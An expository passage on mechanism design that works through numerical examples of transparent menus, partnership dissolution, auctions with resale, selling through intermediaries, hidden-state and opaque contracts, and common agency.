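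The replacement preserves the bidders' expected payoffs but may change who gets what. Suppose a regulator lets the higher of two bidders buy an innovation, but forbids the sale if their values differ by more than 0.4, so that neither can drive the other out of the market. In the replacement that Gershkov and colleagues construct, each bidder wins with probability equal to his own value or 0.4, whichever is smaller. If the values are 1 and 0.1, the original rule forbids the sale, but under the replacement the bidder with the higher value wins 40 per cent of the time, which is the outcome the regulator wanted to prevent.

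A dominant-strategy incentive-compatible mechanism may need lotteries to match the payoffs of a Bayesian incentive-compatible one. *Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025) shows that when there are two alternatives, a dominant-strategy mechanism without lotteries can be payoff-equivalent to a Bayesian mechanism only if the two mechanisms lead to the same allocation.

### What equivalence leaves out

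The theorem concerns incentives, but a menu must also satisfy ex post participation. Gershkov and colleagues show that their counterpart mechanism satisfies it if the original satisfied interim participation, assuming that refusing is worth zero to every type and that no outcome is worse for a higher type than for a lower one. The lowest type is then always closest to refusing. The construction divides his expected gain among the cases he might face in proportion to his share in each, so he never takes a loss.

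Under these conditions, a principal who writes the contract in her own interest loses nothing by offering menus. She can replace her best contract with Bayesian incentives with its counterpart, which gives her the same average payoff. The agent's constraints then hold for each of her types, so each type could offer its own part of the contract openly. Her average public-information payoff is therefore at least as high as her average payoff from her best contract.

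The two-project example meets the four conditions of the equivalence theorem but not the conditions on participation. Let x be 0 for an agent of type a and 1 for type b. Project A is then worth −x to him and project B is worth x − 1, so a higher type is worse off with A. Adding x to the value of every outcome does not affect incentives, and it makes A worth 0 and B worth 2x − 1. But refusing is then worth x, which differs between the two types. This is why a fixed fee can provide dominant-strategy incentives at no cost in that example while ex post participation still fails.

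When one of the four conditions fails, requiring dominant-strategy incentives can by itself lower the principal's payoff, though sometimes only slightly. In one example by Gershkov and colleagues, a seller auctions two units to two bidders. Each bidder's values for a first and second unit are equally likely to be (1, 1), (2, 1) or (5, 3). If both units must sell, the seller earns at most 4.24 with Bayesian incentives and 4.22 with dominant-strategy incentives. The same example can be reinterpreted as one in which bidders have a single type and non-linear payoffs. For correlated types, Gershkov and colleagues cite an example by Crémer and McLean in which the seller can take the whole surplus only with Bayesian incentives. *Wherefore BIC = DIC?* (2026) cites later work on correlated types and non-linear payoffs.

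### Dissolving a partnership

Two partners each own half of a company. Their values for the whole company are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An outsider, such as the lawyer who drafts their partnership agreement, wants the partner with the higher value to own the whole company. One partner, the proposer, has value v and chooses a price list from those the outsider allows. The other partner, the agent, has value w and either picks an item from the list or refuses. If the agent refuses, each partner keeps half.

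The list for a proposer with value v needs only two items. The agent can pay a(v) for her half or accept b(v) for his own. He should buy if w is above v and sell if w is below it, so at w = v he must be indifferent. Buying leaves him with v − a(v) and selling leaves him with b(v), so

a(v) + b(v) = v.

The proposer gets the same payoff whichever item the other party picks. If he buys, she receives a(v). If he sells, she pays b(v) for a company worth v, which also leaves her with a(v).

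Next, she must not want to offer the list meant for some other value s. If she did, the agent would buy with probability 1 − s and sell with probability s, and she would expect

(1 − s)a(s) + s(v − b(s)) = a(s) + s(v − s).

Honesty requires a(v) to be at least this much. A proposer with value s must not want the list for v either, so a(s) must be at least a(v) + v(s − v). For s below v, the two conditions together put a(v) − a(s) between s(v − s) and v(v − s). As s approaches v, this means that a rises at the rate v, so

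a(v) = v²/2 + k

for some constant k. Only k remains to be chosen, and it moves money from the agent to the proposer.

The proposer could keep her half, which is worth v/2, so she needs k to be at least v(1 − v)/2 for every v. This bound is largest at v = 1/2, so k must be at least 1/8. The agent is closest to refusing when his value equals hers, because he then gets v − a(v) from either item, compared with v/2 from refusing. He therefore needs k to be at most v(1 − v)/2 for every v, and this bound is zero when v is 0 or 1. No constant k satisfies both conditions.

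With k at 1/8, a proposer with value 1 would let the agent buy for 5/8 or sell for 3/8. If the agent's value is also close to 1, his half is worth nearly 1/2, so he would lose about 1/8 whether he bought or sold, and he refuses. The outsider can fix this by paying the agent 1/8 in every case. It can pay less by varying the payment with the proposer's list, since a list for value v requires only (1 − 2v)²/8. This averages 1/24, a quarter of the 1/6 that the partners gain on average when the company goes to the one who values it more.

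Thereze and Vaidya prove that menus cannot dissolve a partnership efficiently without a subsidy, whatever the distribution of values or split of ownership. When the proposer's value is near zero, her payoff barely rises with it, while the worth of her share rises in proportion to it. Menus do achieve efficiency if she owns nothing, the agent's share is no larger than his average value, and an outsider owns the rest.

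When the partners own equal halves and have the same average value, Thereze and Vaidya's formula implies that any subsidy the outsider has to pay is smaller if the partner with the less widely spread values proposes. The agent needs the same subsidy on average either way. But a proposer who faces an agent with widely spread values is less sure whether she will end up buying or selling, so she needs less compensation.

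### What a central mechanism does differently

*Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) shows that a mediator can always dissolve an equal-share partnership efficiently with a sealed-bid game and no subsidy if the partners' values are independent and come from the same distribution. With two partners, the higher bidder gets the company and pays the other the difference between the two bids.

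With uniform values, each partner bids half the square of his value. A partner with value v who bids as if it were s wins with probability s and has an expected payoff of sv − s²/2 + 1/6, where 1/6 is the other's average bid. His best choice is s = v, which gives him v²/2 + 1/6. This has the same form as the proposer's payoff under menus, but the constant is 1/6, which exceeds the 1/8 needed for every partner to take part.

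The partners still risk a loss. If their values are 0.9 and 1, they bid 0.405 and 0.5, and the loser gives up a half worth 0.45 for 0.095. He takes part because his expected payoff is 0.57. The bids must stay hidden until both are submitted, because a partner who saw the bid of 0.405 could bid slightly more and get the company for almost nothing.

Thereze and Vaidya conclude that the partners need a mediator, but in their model the agent can refuse after he sees the proposer's list. If he had to commit before seeing it, the same lists would work without a mediator.

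| When the agent can refuse | Largest k he accepts | Is a subsidy needed? |
|---|---|---|
| After he sees the list | 0 | Yes |
| Before he sees the list, knowing his value | 5/24 | No |
| Before he learns his value | 1/4 | No |

In the middle row, an agent with value w expects (1 + w²)/2 − 1/6 − k. He is closest to refusing when w is 1/2, so k can be at most 5/24. Any k between 1/8 and 5/24 satisfies both partners and preserves the agent's dominant-strategy incentives. The whole gap therefore comes from his right to refuse after seeing the prices. A contract that bound him earlier would not be transparent, because the proposer would choose the prices after he had signed. *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* (2026) proves that no deficit arises under any split of ownership if partners commit before learning their values and those values have the same distribution.

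The failure to reach full efficiency can also make the loss from using menus look larger than it is. Many partnership agreements contain a clause under which one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at it. Suppose the outsider allows only such lists, and let P be the price for the whole company. The proposer expects P(1/2 + v) − P², so she names 1/4 + v/2. Cramton and colleagues point out that this is not always efficient. If the proposer's value is 0.9, she names 0.7, and an agent with value 0.8 then buys the company although the proposer values it more. But the company goes to the partner who values it less only when the two values are fairly close, so the loss is small.

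| Arrangement | Average gain for the two partners | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer can offer any menu | 0.125 | 75% |
| Proposer must name a single price | 0.156 | 94% |
| Sealed bids with a mediator | 0.167 | 100% |

The partners never need a subsidy in the second row, and neither ever does worse than by refusing.

An outsider can also face a gap when a single party owns the asset. Suppose a seller has a cost c, a buyer has a value v, both are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the outsider wants them to trade whenever v exceeds c by at least 1/4. A double auction that splits the difference between their prices does this if the seller asks 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2v/3 + 1/12. With menus, the seller would have to post c + 1/4. She would then sell with probability 3/4 − c, and her incentives require her payoff to rise at that rate as her cost falls. A seller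 with a cost of 0 must therefore earn at least 9/32, or about 0.28. But posting a price of 1/4 earns her only 3/16, or about 0.19, and she cannot make up the difference by charging buyers who refuse to buy. The equivalence theorem applies here, but it guarantees only that the parties' payments balance on average, and in a deal between two people they have to balance every time.

### Why menus do not simplify common values

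The restriction has drawbacks, but under private values it at least makes the modeller's problem easier. But under common values, the agent's choice from a menu depends on his beliefs about the principal, so they can again deter her from making an offer.

In the job-market example from Mylovanov and Tröger, suppose half the workers have productivity 2 and half have productivity 1. When the worker can offer option contracts, the high type earns 1.5 in every equilibrium and the low type earns between 1 and 1.5. The RSW payoffs are 1 for the low type and 1.5 for the high type. Now suppose the worker can offer only fixed terms, or a list from which the employer picks.

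Suppose both types ask for a wage of 1.5 and offer a task of 0.5. Average productivity is 1.5, so the employer breaks even. The low type earns 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the high type earns 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. If the worker proposes anything else, the employer concludes that she is a low type and accepts no wage above 1. Neither type can then earn more than 1 by deviating, so this is an equilibrium. The high type earns 0.25 less than her RSW payoff.

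The earlier option contract, with a wage of 0.99 for no task or 1.98 for a task of 1, would break this equilibrium. The employer would sign it whatever he believed, and the high type would earn 1.48. Letting the employer choose between the same two items would not help, because the task is worth nothing to him and he would always pick the lower wage.

In another equilibrium under the ban, both types ask for a wage of 1 with no task, so the high type earns 1 and the employer keeps an average profit of 0.5. The ban therefore widens the range of the high type's equilibrium payoffs from exactly 1.5 to anything between 1 and 1.5. The flat wage of 1.5 with no task is still an equilibrium outcome, so a modeller who looked only at the best equilibrium would find no loss from the ban.

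The modeller could rule out the low payoffs with a refinement such as the intuitive criterion, but menus were supposed to make such refinements unnecessary. In the equilibrium with a task of 0.5, a low type could not gain by asking for a wage of 2 with a task of 1.1, so the employer would have to attribute that request to a high type and accept it.

### Contracts that leave the principal no discretion

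In *The Strategically Ignorant Principal* (2013), Bedard notes that several papers on informed employers allow only contracts that leave the principal nothing to decide after the agent accepts. These papers then exclude the poor equilibria with a refinement, or by assuming that the types separate with the least loss to the principal. Bedard shows that option contracts (menu contracts in that paper) make the refinement or assumption unnecessary because they guarantee the principal her RSW payoff.

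A version of Bedard's example illustrates the argument. A manufacturer sells cars to a dealer and privately knows whether a new production process works. If it does, each car costs 3 to make, and the dealer can resell y cars at 9 − y each. If it does not, each car costs 4 to make, and the dealer can resell y cars at only 8 − y each because they come only in black. Suppose the dealer takes any unexpected offer as a sign that the process has failed. If the process has failed, the manufacturer can sell 2 cars for a total of 12 and earn 4. If it works, the manufacturer's best offer that the dealer would accept is 2.5 cars for a total of 13.75, which earns the manufacturer 6.25 and leaves the dealer 2.5.

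An option contract lets the manufacturer choose between 2 cars for 12 and 4 cars for 19.9 after the dealer has signed. If the process has failed, the larger order would earn 3.9, so the manufacturer chooses the smaller one and earns 4. If the process works, the larger order earns 7.9. The dealer never loses money, so he signs whatever he believes about the process, and his suspicion can no longer limit the manufacturer to 6.25.

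The restriction also affects conclusions about whether a principal should gather information. Suppose the process works half the time. A manufacturer who does not know whether it works can sell 2.5 cars for 15 and earn 6.25 on average. An informed manufacturer earns 5.125 in the worst equilibrium without option contracts and about 6 with them. Being informed therefore seems to lower earnings by up to 1.125 under the restriction, but by at most 0.25 without it. Bedard warns that the restriction can skew results towards ignorance.

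Bedard's *Essays on Mechanism Design and the Informed Principal Problem* (2013) extends the comparison to moral hazard, with an employer who knows how productive a task is and an employee who chooses how hard to work. For example, a law firm may know its chances of winning a case before it assigns an attorney. When effort raises the chance of success more in the better task, the worst equilibrium without discretion pays the employer strictly less on average than the RSW contract. In that equilibrium, both types of employer offer the contract that suits the poorer task, because the employee would take any other offer as a sign of a poor task.

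Bedard concludes that the RSW payoff is again a guaranteed minimum when the employer can offer option contracts. But this assumes that the employee draws the right conclusion from the employer's choice of option and works accordingly. In Clark's later example with a half share of the profit, the employee can take the better firm's choice as a sign of a poor task and work less, so the guarantee fails. Bedard's argument is therefore more secure in cases like the car dealer's, where the agent has nothing left to do after the principal chooses.

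## Solving applied models with transparent menus

Transparent menus are most useful when a contract is one step in a longer model. Working backwards, the modeller can solve that step and use the solution in the rest of the model. Zheng's model of auctions with resale is an example.

### Reselling an object

In Zheng's opening example, a seller has an object that is worth nothing to him. A strong bidder's value for it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, and everybody knows that a weak bidder's value is 2. The seller cannot stop whoever buys the object from offering it to the other bidder at a price of her choice. If the seller has to set the same reserve price for both bidders, the best price is 5. The strong bidder pays it half the time, so the seller earns 2.5 on average.

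If the seller could ban resale, the seller would profit from favouring the weak bidder. The strong bidder's virtual value is 2v − 10, which exceeds 2 only if v is above 6. The seller would therefore offer him the object for 6 and, if he refused, sell it to the weak bidder for 2, for an expected revenue of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6.

This plan fails when resale is possible. Suppose the strong bidder accepts whenever his value is above 6. If he refuses, the weak bidder knows that his value is below 6, and her best resale price is 4, halfway between 2 and 6. A strong bidder with a value of 7 would then rather refuse the seller's offer and buy from her for 4.

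In Zheng's solution, the seller offers the object only to the weak bidder, for 3.6. The weak bidder has learned nothing about the strong bidder, so she asks him for 6, halfway between 2 and 10, and keeps the object if he refuses. She expects 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6 and just breaks even. The seller earns as much as if resale were impossible. This works only if the weak bidder can commit to the price of 6. If the strong bidder could name the resale price, he would offer 2, and she would pay the seller no more than 2.

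The weak bidder becomes a principal when she resells. Everybody knows her value, so unlike the resellers in Zheng's general model, she has no private information.

Suppose a favoured bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 6 and her rival's is uniform between 0 and 10. Their virtual values are 2v − 6 and 2v − 10, so the seller wants the rival to end up with the object only if his value exceeds hers by more than 2. Under the transparency restriction, a favoured bidder who wins can only post a resale price, and she sets it halfway between her own value and the highest value her rival might have. The seller can influence that price through the rule for choosing the winner, because the favoured bidder learns something about her rival's value from winning. The table shows three possible rules when her value is 4.

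| She wins if her rival's value is | Her resale price | The rival ends up with the object if his value is above |
|---|---|---|
| At most 6 | 5 | 5 |
| At most 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Anything | 7 | 7 |

The seller wants the cutoff in the last column to be 6. The first rule would be right if resale were impossible, but with resale the rival gets the object too often. Under the third rule he gets it too rarely, because the other bidder acts as a monopolist who knows nothing about him. The second rule adds 4 to her bid before comparing it with his, and gives the right cutoff at each of her possible values. Zheng compares this to the bid credits that the US government gave small firms and firms owned by women or minorities in a 1994 spectrum auction.

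The seller also has to choose payments that make honest bidding worthwhile. The minimum bids are 3 for the favoured bidder and 5 for her rival, where their virtual values reach zero. If she bids v and wins, she pays ((v + 2)² + 25) / (2(v + 4)), which is 3.81 when v is 4. If he wins, he pays v + 2, or 5 if she bid below her minimum. Since she would also have charged him v + 2 to resell, he gains nothing by bidding low and buying later. A favoured bidder with a value of 4 expects to gain 0.55 from bidding 4, and 0.525 from bidding either 3 or 5. The seller earns 3.4 on average, again as much as if resale were impossible.

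Without the restriction, the modeller would have to solve an informed principal problem instead of using a simple resale price. The favoured bidder could offer her rival an option contract, and his answer would depend on what he believed about her value. That belief would depend on the rules of the first auction, on what the seller announced afterwards, and on the offer itself. The seller would need to know the resale outcome for every possible auction, since bids depend on the expected profit from resale.

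Mylovanov and Tröger proved in 2008 that a seller's private cost is irrelevant when types are independent, but Zheng's auction links the two bidders' values, so their result does not remove this difficulty by itself. A winner with a value of 3 knows that her rival's value is at most 7, while a winner with a value of 5 knows only that it is at most 9. The link disappears if the seller announces the winning bid, because the rival then knows the winner's value, provided the winner bid honestly. Zheng's auction for three or more bidders includes such an announcement.

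### Auctions with three or more bidders

Suppose a third bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 12. The right inflation now depends on which two bidders are compared. The first bidder needs 4 extra against the second and 6 extra against the third, and the second needs 2 extra against the third. These numbers are consistent, but under other distributions the first bidder could beat the second, the second could beat the third, and the third could beat the first. Zheng rules out such cycles with a condition called Transitivity.

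The winner may also prefer a different buyer from the one the seller would choose. Let K be the difference between the winner's value and her virtual value, and let f be the density of a loser's value. At the loser's cutoff, the seller is indifferent between him and the winner. When the winner resells, the loser's virtual value for her is

the seller's figure + K × f(cutoff) / f(his value).

With uniform distributions the density is constant, so the winner adds the same K to every loser's virtual value and ranks the losers as the seller does. A winner with a value of 4 has a K of 2, so if the second bidder's virtual value is 3 for the seller, it is 5 for the winner. But say the third bidder's virtual value is 2.9 for the seller, and his density is 10 per cent lower at his value than at his cutoff. His virtual value for the winner is then 2.9 + 2/0.9, or about 5.1. She sells to him, although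 the seller would have preferred the second bidder. Zheng excludes this with a condition called Invariance, but calls it very restrictive.

When the conditions hold, the seller can run an auction in rounds. The most favoured bidder leads the first round and wins unless others outbid her inflated bid. If any do, the most favoured of them leads the next round. The winner then updates her beliefs and uses the same kind of auction to offer the object to the bidders ranked behind her, as does each later owner. Each reseller therefore wants what the first seller wants. The object can pass through every bidder in turn, starting with the one whose value is least uncertain.

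Zheng's only example with three or more bidders had uniform distributions. In *A note on Zheng's conditions for implementing an optimal auction with resale*, Mylovanov and Tröger (2005) studied how restrictive the conditions are. With two bidders, the inflation rule works whenever the rival's density never rises. If it rises somewhere, the rule still works for some distributions of the favoured bidder's value but not for others. With three or more bidders, fixing the range of each bidder's values and the last bidder's distribution leaves at most one possible distribution for each bidder from the second to the next-to-last. The first bidder's distribution stays largely free. If all bidders from the second onwards have the same range, they must also have the same distribution, so the object changes hands at most once after the auction.

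In *A Characterization of the Conditions for Optimal Auction with Resale*, Mylovanov and Tröger (2006) proved that Invariance implies both Transitivity and the condition that a higher bid must never receive a lower inflated value, so the modeller has to check only Invariance. They also showed how to build examples. The modeller chooses a distribution for the last bidder whose density never rises and a nested set of ranges for the others, and a differential equation then gives the remaining distributions, many of which are not uniform. The paper also corrects an error in Zheng's statement of Invariance, which Zheng's own uniform example would have violated as printed. The published version, *Optimal auction with resale. A characterization of the conditions* (Mylovanov and Tröger, 2009), concludes that Zheng's result applies more generally than one may have thought.

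### A division that overspends

In the second model, an organisation relies on one of its divisions to buy from a supplier. Thereze and Vaidya assume that the division privately learns the benefit b of each unit and is willing to spend up to b on it. The organisation values a unit at a lower amount v(b), for example because the division ignores what else the money could buy. The organisation cannot deal with the supplier or pay the division a bonus, but it can decide which menus the division may offer.

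The best policy is to allow the division's preferred menus up to a cap. A division whose benefit is below the cap offers the menu it would have chosen anyway, and one whose benefit is above the cap offers the most generous menu allowed. The result requires that the gap between b and v(b) never shrinks as b rises, and that the distribution of b satisfies a standard regularity condition. It requires only weak assumptions about the supplier's costs.

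For example, suppose the division needs one unit, which it values at b and the organisation values at b/2. Both b and the supplier's cost are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The supplier accepts a price p with probability p, so the division's expected payoff is (b − p)p, which it maximises by offering b/2. The organisation then pays exactly what the unit is worth to it and earns nothing.

Now suppose the organisation caps the price at c. Divisions with b below 2c are unaffected, and the organisation earns nothing from them. The others offer c, so the organisation earns (b/2 − c)c from each. Averaged over all values of b, this comes to

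c(1/2 − c)²,

which is largest at c = 1/6. The cap binds for divisions with a benefit above 1/3, and the organisation earns 1/54. Those divisions have an average benefit of 2/3, so the unit is worth 1/3 to the organisation on average, and a buyer with a value of 1/3 would choose a price of 1/6.

| Arrangement | The organisation earns |
|---|---|
| Division chooses any price | 0 |
| Organisation sets one price, 1/8, without knowing b | 1/64, or 0.0156 |
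| Division chooses any price up to 1/6 | 1/54, or 0.0185 |
| Organisation knows b and offers b/4 | 1/48, or 0.0208 |

The organisation has no reason to distort the menus below the cap because both parties want to buy any given average quantity as cheaply as possible. For example, a price of 1/6 buys 1/6 of a unit on average and costs 1/36, while a coin toss between no offer and a price of 1/3 buys the same average quantity but costs 1/18.

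The general proof uses the fact that a transparent menu must satisfy the supplier's constraints for each type of division separately. No menu can therefore give a division more than it would earn if it were free to choose, which is b²/4 here. Thereze and Vaidya replace all the supplier's constraints with this one upper limit. If Q(b) is the average quantity that a division of type b buys and F and f are the distribution and density of b, the organisation's payoff is the integral of J(b)Q(b), where

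J(b) = 1 − F(b) − (b − v(b))f(b).

In the example, J(b) is 1 − 3b/2, which stays positive up to b = 2/3. But the best cap is lower, because Q can never fall as b rises, so a larger purchase at one value of b means a larger purchase at every higher value too. The best cap is the point above which J averages zero, which is 1/3. The supplier's costs enter only through the upper limit, so the same argument works when several suppliers compete in an auction.

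When quantities vary, the organisation may not be able to inspect whole menus. It can sometimes publish a maximum price for each quantity instead and let the division offer any combination of the permitted items. The division might then drop items from the middle of a menu. Among the suppliers who would have chosen those items, low-cost ones would move to a larger quantity and high-cost ones to a smaller quantity, so the division might buy more on average than the organisation intends. Thereze and Vaidya show that dropping items does not benefit the division when a supplier's cost is a cost type times a convex function of quantity and higher cost types are at least as common as lower ones.

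If the organisation could allow any mechanism, its own problem would be ordinary, because it could prescribe a single contract in which the division and the supplier both report. In the example, the supplier would sign before the division reported b. He would receive a fixed sum of b²/16 − 1/48 from the organisation's money, whether or not he sold anything, and an offer of b/4 for the unit. The fixed sum averages zero, so he would sign whatever his cost. It also gives the division a reason to report truthfully, because reporting x would earn it bx/4 − x²/8 + 1/48, which is largest when x equals b.

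The organisation would earn 1/48, as much as if it knew b, so it loses 1/432 by being restricted to menus. The supplier would have to pay in 1/48 if b turned out to be 0. He would refuse such a contract if the division's offer had already revealed b, so no list of menus can reproduce it. If the organisation let the division choose among general mechanisms instead of prescribing one, it would first have to work out what the supplier would infer from each choice.

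### Selling through an intermediary

In the third model, the seller reaches the final consumer only through an intermediary, who can resell the product or keep it. The seller cannot talk to the consumer but, unlike Zheng's seller, can write the terms of resale into the contract.

Suppose the intermediary's and the consumer's values are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the seller puts no conditions on resale, an intermediary with value t asks the consumer for (1 + t)/2, and having the product is worth (1 + t)²/4 to her. The seller earns the most by charging her 4/9. Intermediaries with values below 1/3 do not buy, so the consumer cannot get the product. The others ask for more than their own value, so some consumers who value the product more than the intermediary do not get it. The seller's expected revenue is 8/27, or about 0.296.

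If the seller could run an auction between the two, it would sell to whichever had the higher value, with a reserve price of 1/2, and earn 5/12, or about 0.417. The seller can earn the same amount through the intermediary with two clauses. The first is resale price maintenance, under which the intermediary chooses a resale price p of at least 1/2 and the wholesale price depends on her choice. The second is a buyback policy, under which the seller refunds 1/2 for an unsold unit. The wholesale price is

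p − p²/2 + 1/8.

| Resale price | Wholesale price | Intermediary's margin on a sale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.545 | 0.055 |
| 0.8 | 0.605 | 0.195 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |

An intermediary with a value of 0.8 does best with a resale price of 0.8. She gains 0.195 whether or not the consumer buys, because if he does not, she keeps a product worth 0.8 to her. At a resale price of 0.6 or 1, her expected gain would be only 0.175. Under the schedule, every intermediary with a value above 1/2 sets a resale price equal to her value, so the product goes to whoever values it more.

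An intermediary with a value of 0.2 chooses a resale price of 0.5. She makes no profit on a sale, but she can return an unsold unit for what she paid, so she has no reason to refuse. Without the buyback policy, she would expect to lose money and would not stock the product.

| | No conditions on resale | Price maintenance and buyback |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | 0.296 | 0.417 |
| Intermediary | 0.173 | 0.083 |
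| Consumer | 0.012 | 0.083 |

The seller and the consumer gain at the intermediary's expense. The intermediary still profits from her private information, but no longer from being the consumer's only source.

Thereze and Vaidya prove the general result for cases in which the consumer's demand is at least as strong as the intermediary's. The seller then wants a resale price that is at least the intermediary's value but no more than the price the intermediary would choose. The first two bidders in the resale example show the same pattern. The seller wanted the favoured bidder, whose value was 4, to resell at 6 instead of the 7 she would have charged if she had learned nothing about her rival. To lower the resale price, Zheng's seller had to change the favoured bidder's beliefs about her rival, whereas the seller in this model can reward a lower price directly.

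Without the restriction, the modeller would have to consider every contract that an intermediary with a private value might offer the consumer, and how the consumer would interpret each one. Doing so would not change the answer here. The auction earns the most that the seller could get by dealing with both parties directly, even if their constraints had to hold only on average, so no option contract could earn more. The auction can also give the consumer dominant-strategy incentives and satisfy his participation constraint ex post, so a list of menus can reproduce it.

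## Checking for settings where menus do not simplify

Menus simplified the three applied models because the agent could choose an option without considering what the menu revealed about the principal. They lose this advantage when the agent has to decide how hard to work on a task that the principal understands better than he does. They can also lose it when several principals deal with the same agents.

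### Simple contracts that are hard to compute

*Hiring for An Uncertain Task* (Castiglioni and Chen, 2024) studies a principal who knows how difficult a task is and an agent who does not. The agent chooses an action that the principal cannot see, and the chance of each outcome depends on his action and on a state that only she observes. She can pay him according to the outcome, but cannot make him pay her. She can also send him signals about the state.

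The principal commits to the payments and to a rule for sending signals before she learns the state. Her offer therefore cannot reveal anything about the state, so this is a related problem, not the informed principal problem.

Castiglioni and Chen compare three classes of contract. In an ambiguous contract, the payments may depend on the signal and the state, so the agent does not know exactly what he will earn for each outcome. In a menu of explicit contracts, the payments may depend only on the signal, so he knows them before he acts. The signal determines which contract in the menu applies, rather than the agent choosing one. A single explicit contract has the same payments for every signal and state.

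An example adapted from theirs shows how the classes differ. Success is worth 10 to the principal, and working costs the agent 5. The task is equally likely to be hard or easy. Working raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.8 if the task is hard and from 0.2 to 1 if it is easy.

| Contract | Pay for success if hard | Pay for success if easy | She earns on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single contract, state hidden | 6.67 | 6.67 | 3.00 |
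| Explicit menu, state revealed | 7.14 | 6.25 | 3.02 |
| Ambiguous contract, state hidden | 14.29 | 0 | 3.29 |

The ambiguous contract earns the most because pay is a better incentive when the task is hard. An idle agent succeeds only an eighth as often as a working one when the task is hard, and a fifth as often when it is easy. The agent works in both states only because he does not know which one he is in. The principal must also commit to the contract, because if she could report the state herself after a success, she would always call the task easy and pay nothing.

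The agent works under both signals of the explicit menu, but merging them into one lowers her earnings from 3.02 to 3.00. A modeller therefore cannot assume that one signal per action is enough. Castiglioni and Chen leave open how many signals the best menu needs.

They also ask how quickly a computer can find a good contract when there are many states, actions and outcomes. This is difficult because the principal chooses both the signal probabilities and the payments, which are multiplied together. With ambiguous contracts, every combination of signal and state has its own payment, so an algorithm can treat each product of a probability and a payment as one unknown, solve a linear program, and divide to recover the payments. With an explicit menu, the payments must be the same in every state that shares a signal, and this condition is not linear in the products.

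Their exact results are as follows.

- **Ambiguous contracts.** For any ζ > 0, an algorithm finds a contract that earns within ζ of the upper limit, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and log(1/ζ). An exactly optimal contract may not exist, because the principal may always gain by making a signal rarer and a payment larger.
- **Menus of explicit contracts.** There is a constant ρ > 0 such that finding a menu that earns within ρ of the upper limit is NP-hard. The proof gives a ρ of about 0.021 when all costs and rewards lie between 0 and 1.
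- **Single explicit contracts.** There is a constant ε > 0 such that finding a contract that earns at least 1 − ε times the maximum is NP-hard. An optimal contract always exists here, and one signal for each action is enough.

A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem could be used to efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. But these hardness results concern worst cases. In the hard cases behind the result on single contracts, an algorithm must distinguish a profit of 0.67820 from one of 0.67802, so that proof rules out only very precise approximations. If payments cannot exceed a fixed limit, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal explicit menu in quasi-polynomial time, which grows somewhat faster than polynomial time.

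Linear contracts, which give the agent a fixed share of the reward, are easier still. The algorithm tries shares of 0, ε, 2ε and so on up to 1. Rounding the best share up to the next one on the list costs the principal at most ε, because a larger share never leads the agent to choose an action with a smaller expected reward. This works for single linear contracts and for menus of them.

### Revealing the state to a team

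The principal could avoid much of the search by always revealing the state and using the best contract for it. In *Transparency in Team Contracts*, Dütting, Li and colleagues (2026) measure what she loses by doing so when a project either succeeds or fails and each agent either works or does not. They call this policy full transparency, referring to what the agents know about the state. Zheng's definition of transparency is about whether the principal can influence the outcome after her offer.

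With one agent, the principal earns at most 9/8 as much from the best combination of signals and explicit contracts as from full transparency. With several agents who are substitutes, meaning that each adds less when more of the others work, the principal earns at most 4/3 as much. For such teams, a polynomial-time algorithm that reveals the state and then computes the payments gives the principal at least 1/3.081 of the maximum.

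If the agents are complements, meaning each adds more when others work, the loss has no such limit. Suppose each of two agents has a cost of 0.4, and success is worth 1. The project always succeeds if both work. If only one works, it succeeds with probability 1/3 when the state favours him and never otherwise.

If the agents know the state, the favoured agent adds 1 to the chance of success and needs a share of 0.4 to work. The other agent adds only 2/3 and needs a share of 0.4 ÷ 2/3 = 0.6, so nothing is left for the principal. She cannot profit from one agent alone, since his work is worth at most 1/3 and costs 0.4. But if neither agent knows which of them the state favours, each adds 5/6 on average and needs a share of 0.48, which leaves the principal 0.04. She therefore makes a profit only if she hides the state.

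### Contracts that agents take at face value

*Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025) uses "ambiguous contract" differently, to mean a set of ordinary contracts, any of which the principal may apply. To make the offer credible, she must be indifferent among them given how the agent responds. The uncertainty comes from the set she offers, whereas in Castiglioni and Chen's model it comes from the state.

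In both cases, the agent takes his uncertainty into account. *Opaque Contracts* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2023) instead assumes that agents accept an incomplete description at face value. In a version of its example, a firm has two divisions of equal size. An employee who makes effort a meets his target with probability a and incurs disutility a². A bonus of x is worth √x to him, so he chooses an effort of √x/2. Meeting a target is worth 1 to the firm, and each dollar of bonus costs the firm 1 in the first division but only 0.25 in the second.

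If the firm announces a bonus for each division, the best bonuses are 1/3 in the first and 4/3 in the second, and the firm earns 0.289 per employee. It could instead tell everyone that half of those who meet their targets will get 1/4 and the other half will get 2. It would then pay 1/4 in the first division and 2 in the second. Everyone chooses an effort of 0.479, and the firm earns 0.299 per employee. If employees in the first division knew their bonus, they would choose an effort of only 0.25.

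The announcement is accurate, because Haupt and Hitzig require the payments within each group to match the distribution the firm described. The scheme works because employees do not realize that their bonus depends on their division. Haupt and Hitzig justify this assumption by noting that the bonus could depend on many other things, such as region or remote work. An employee who reasoned like the warehouse guard would ask which division was cheaper to reward.

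The firm's gain from opacity approaches zero as employees become more risk averse, because the firm has to compensate them for the added uncertainty. In an application to ride-hailing, opaque pay increases drivers' average welfare but can leave some drivers worse off.

### Informed principals who share an agent

In common agency, several principals contract separately with the same agent, as when two firms sell through one retailer. If the principals have no private information, the extended taxation principle lets the modeller assume that each offers a menu. Galperti shows that this principle and the inscrutability principle both fail when principals are informed.

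The warehouse example can show why the inscrutability principle fails. Suppose the guard also wants to work at a shop that lets him choose the day or night shift, and he has to answer both employers at the same time. If the warehouse owner posts a contract for the shift she needs, he can choose the other shift at the shop. If she offers one contract and names the shift only after he signs, he has to choose his shop shift without knowing hers, so the two jobs clash half the time.

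A merged offer could replace the revealing ones if the owner were the guard's only employer. It cannot here because the guard also uses the information in his dealings with the shop.

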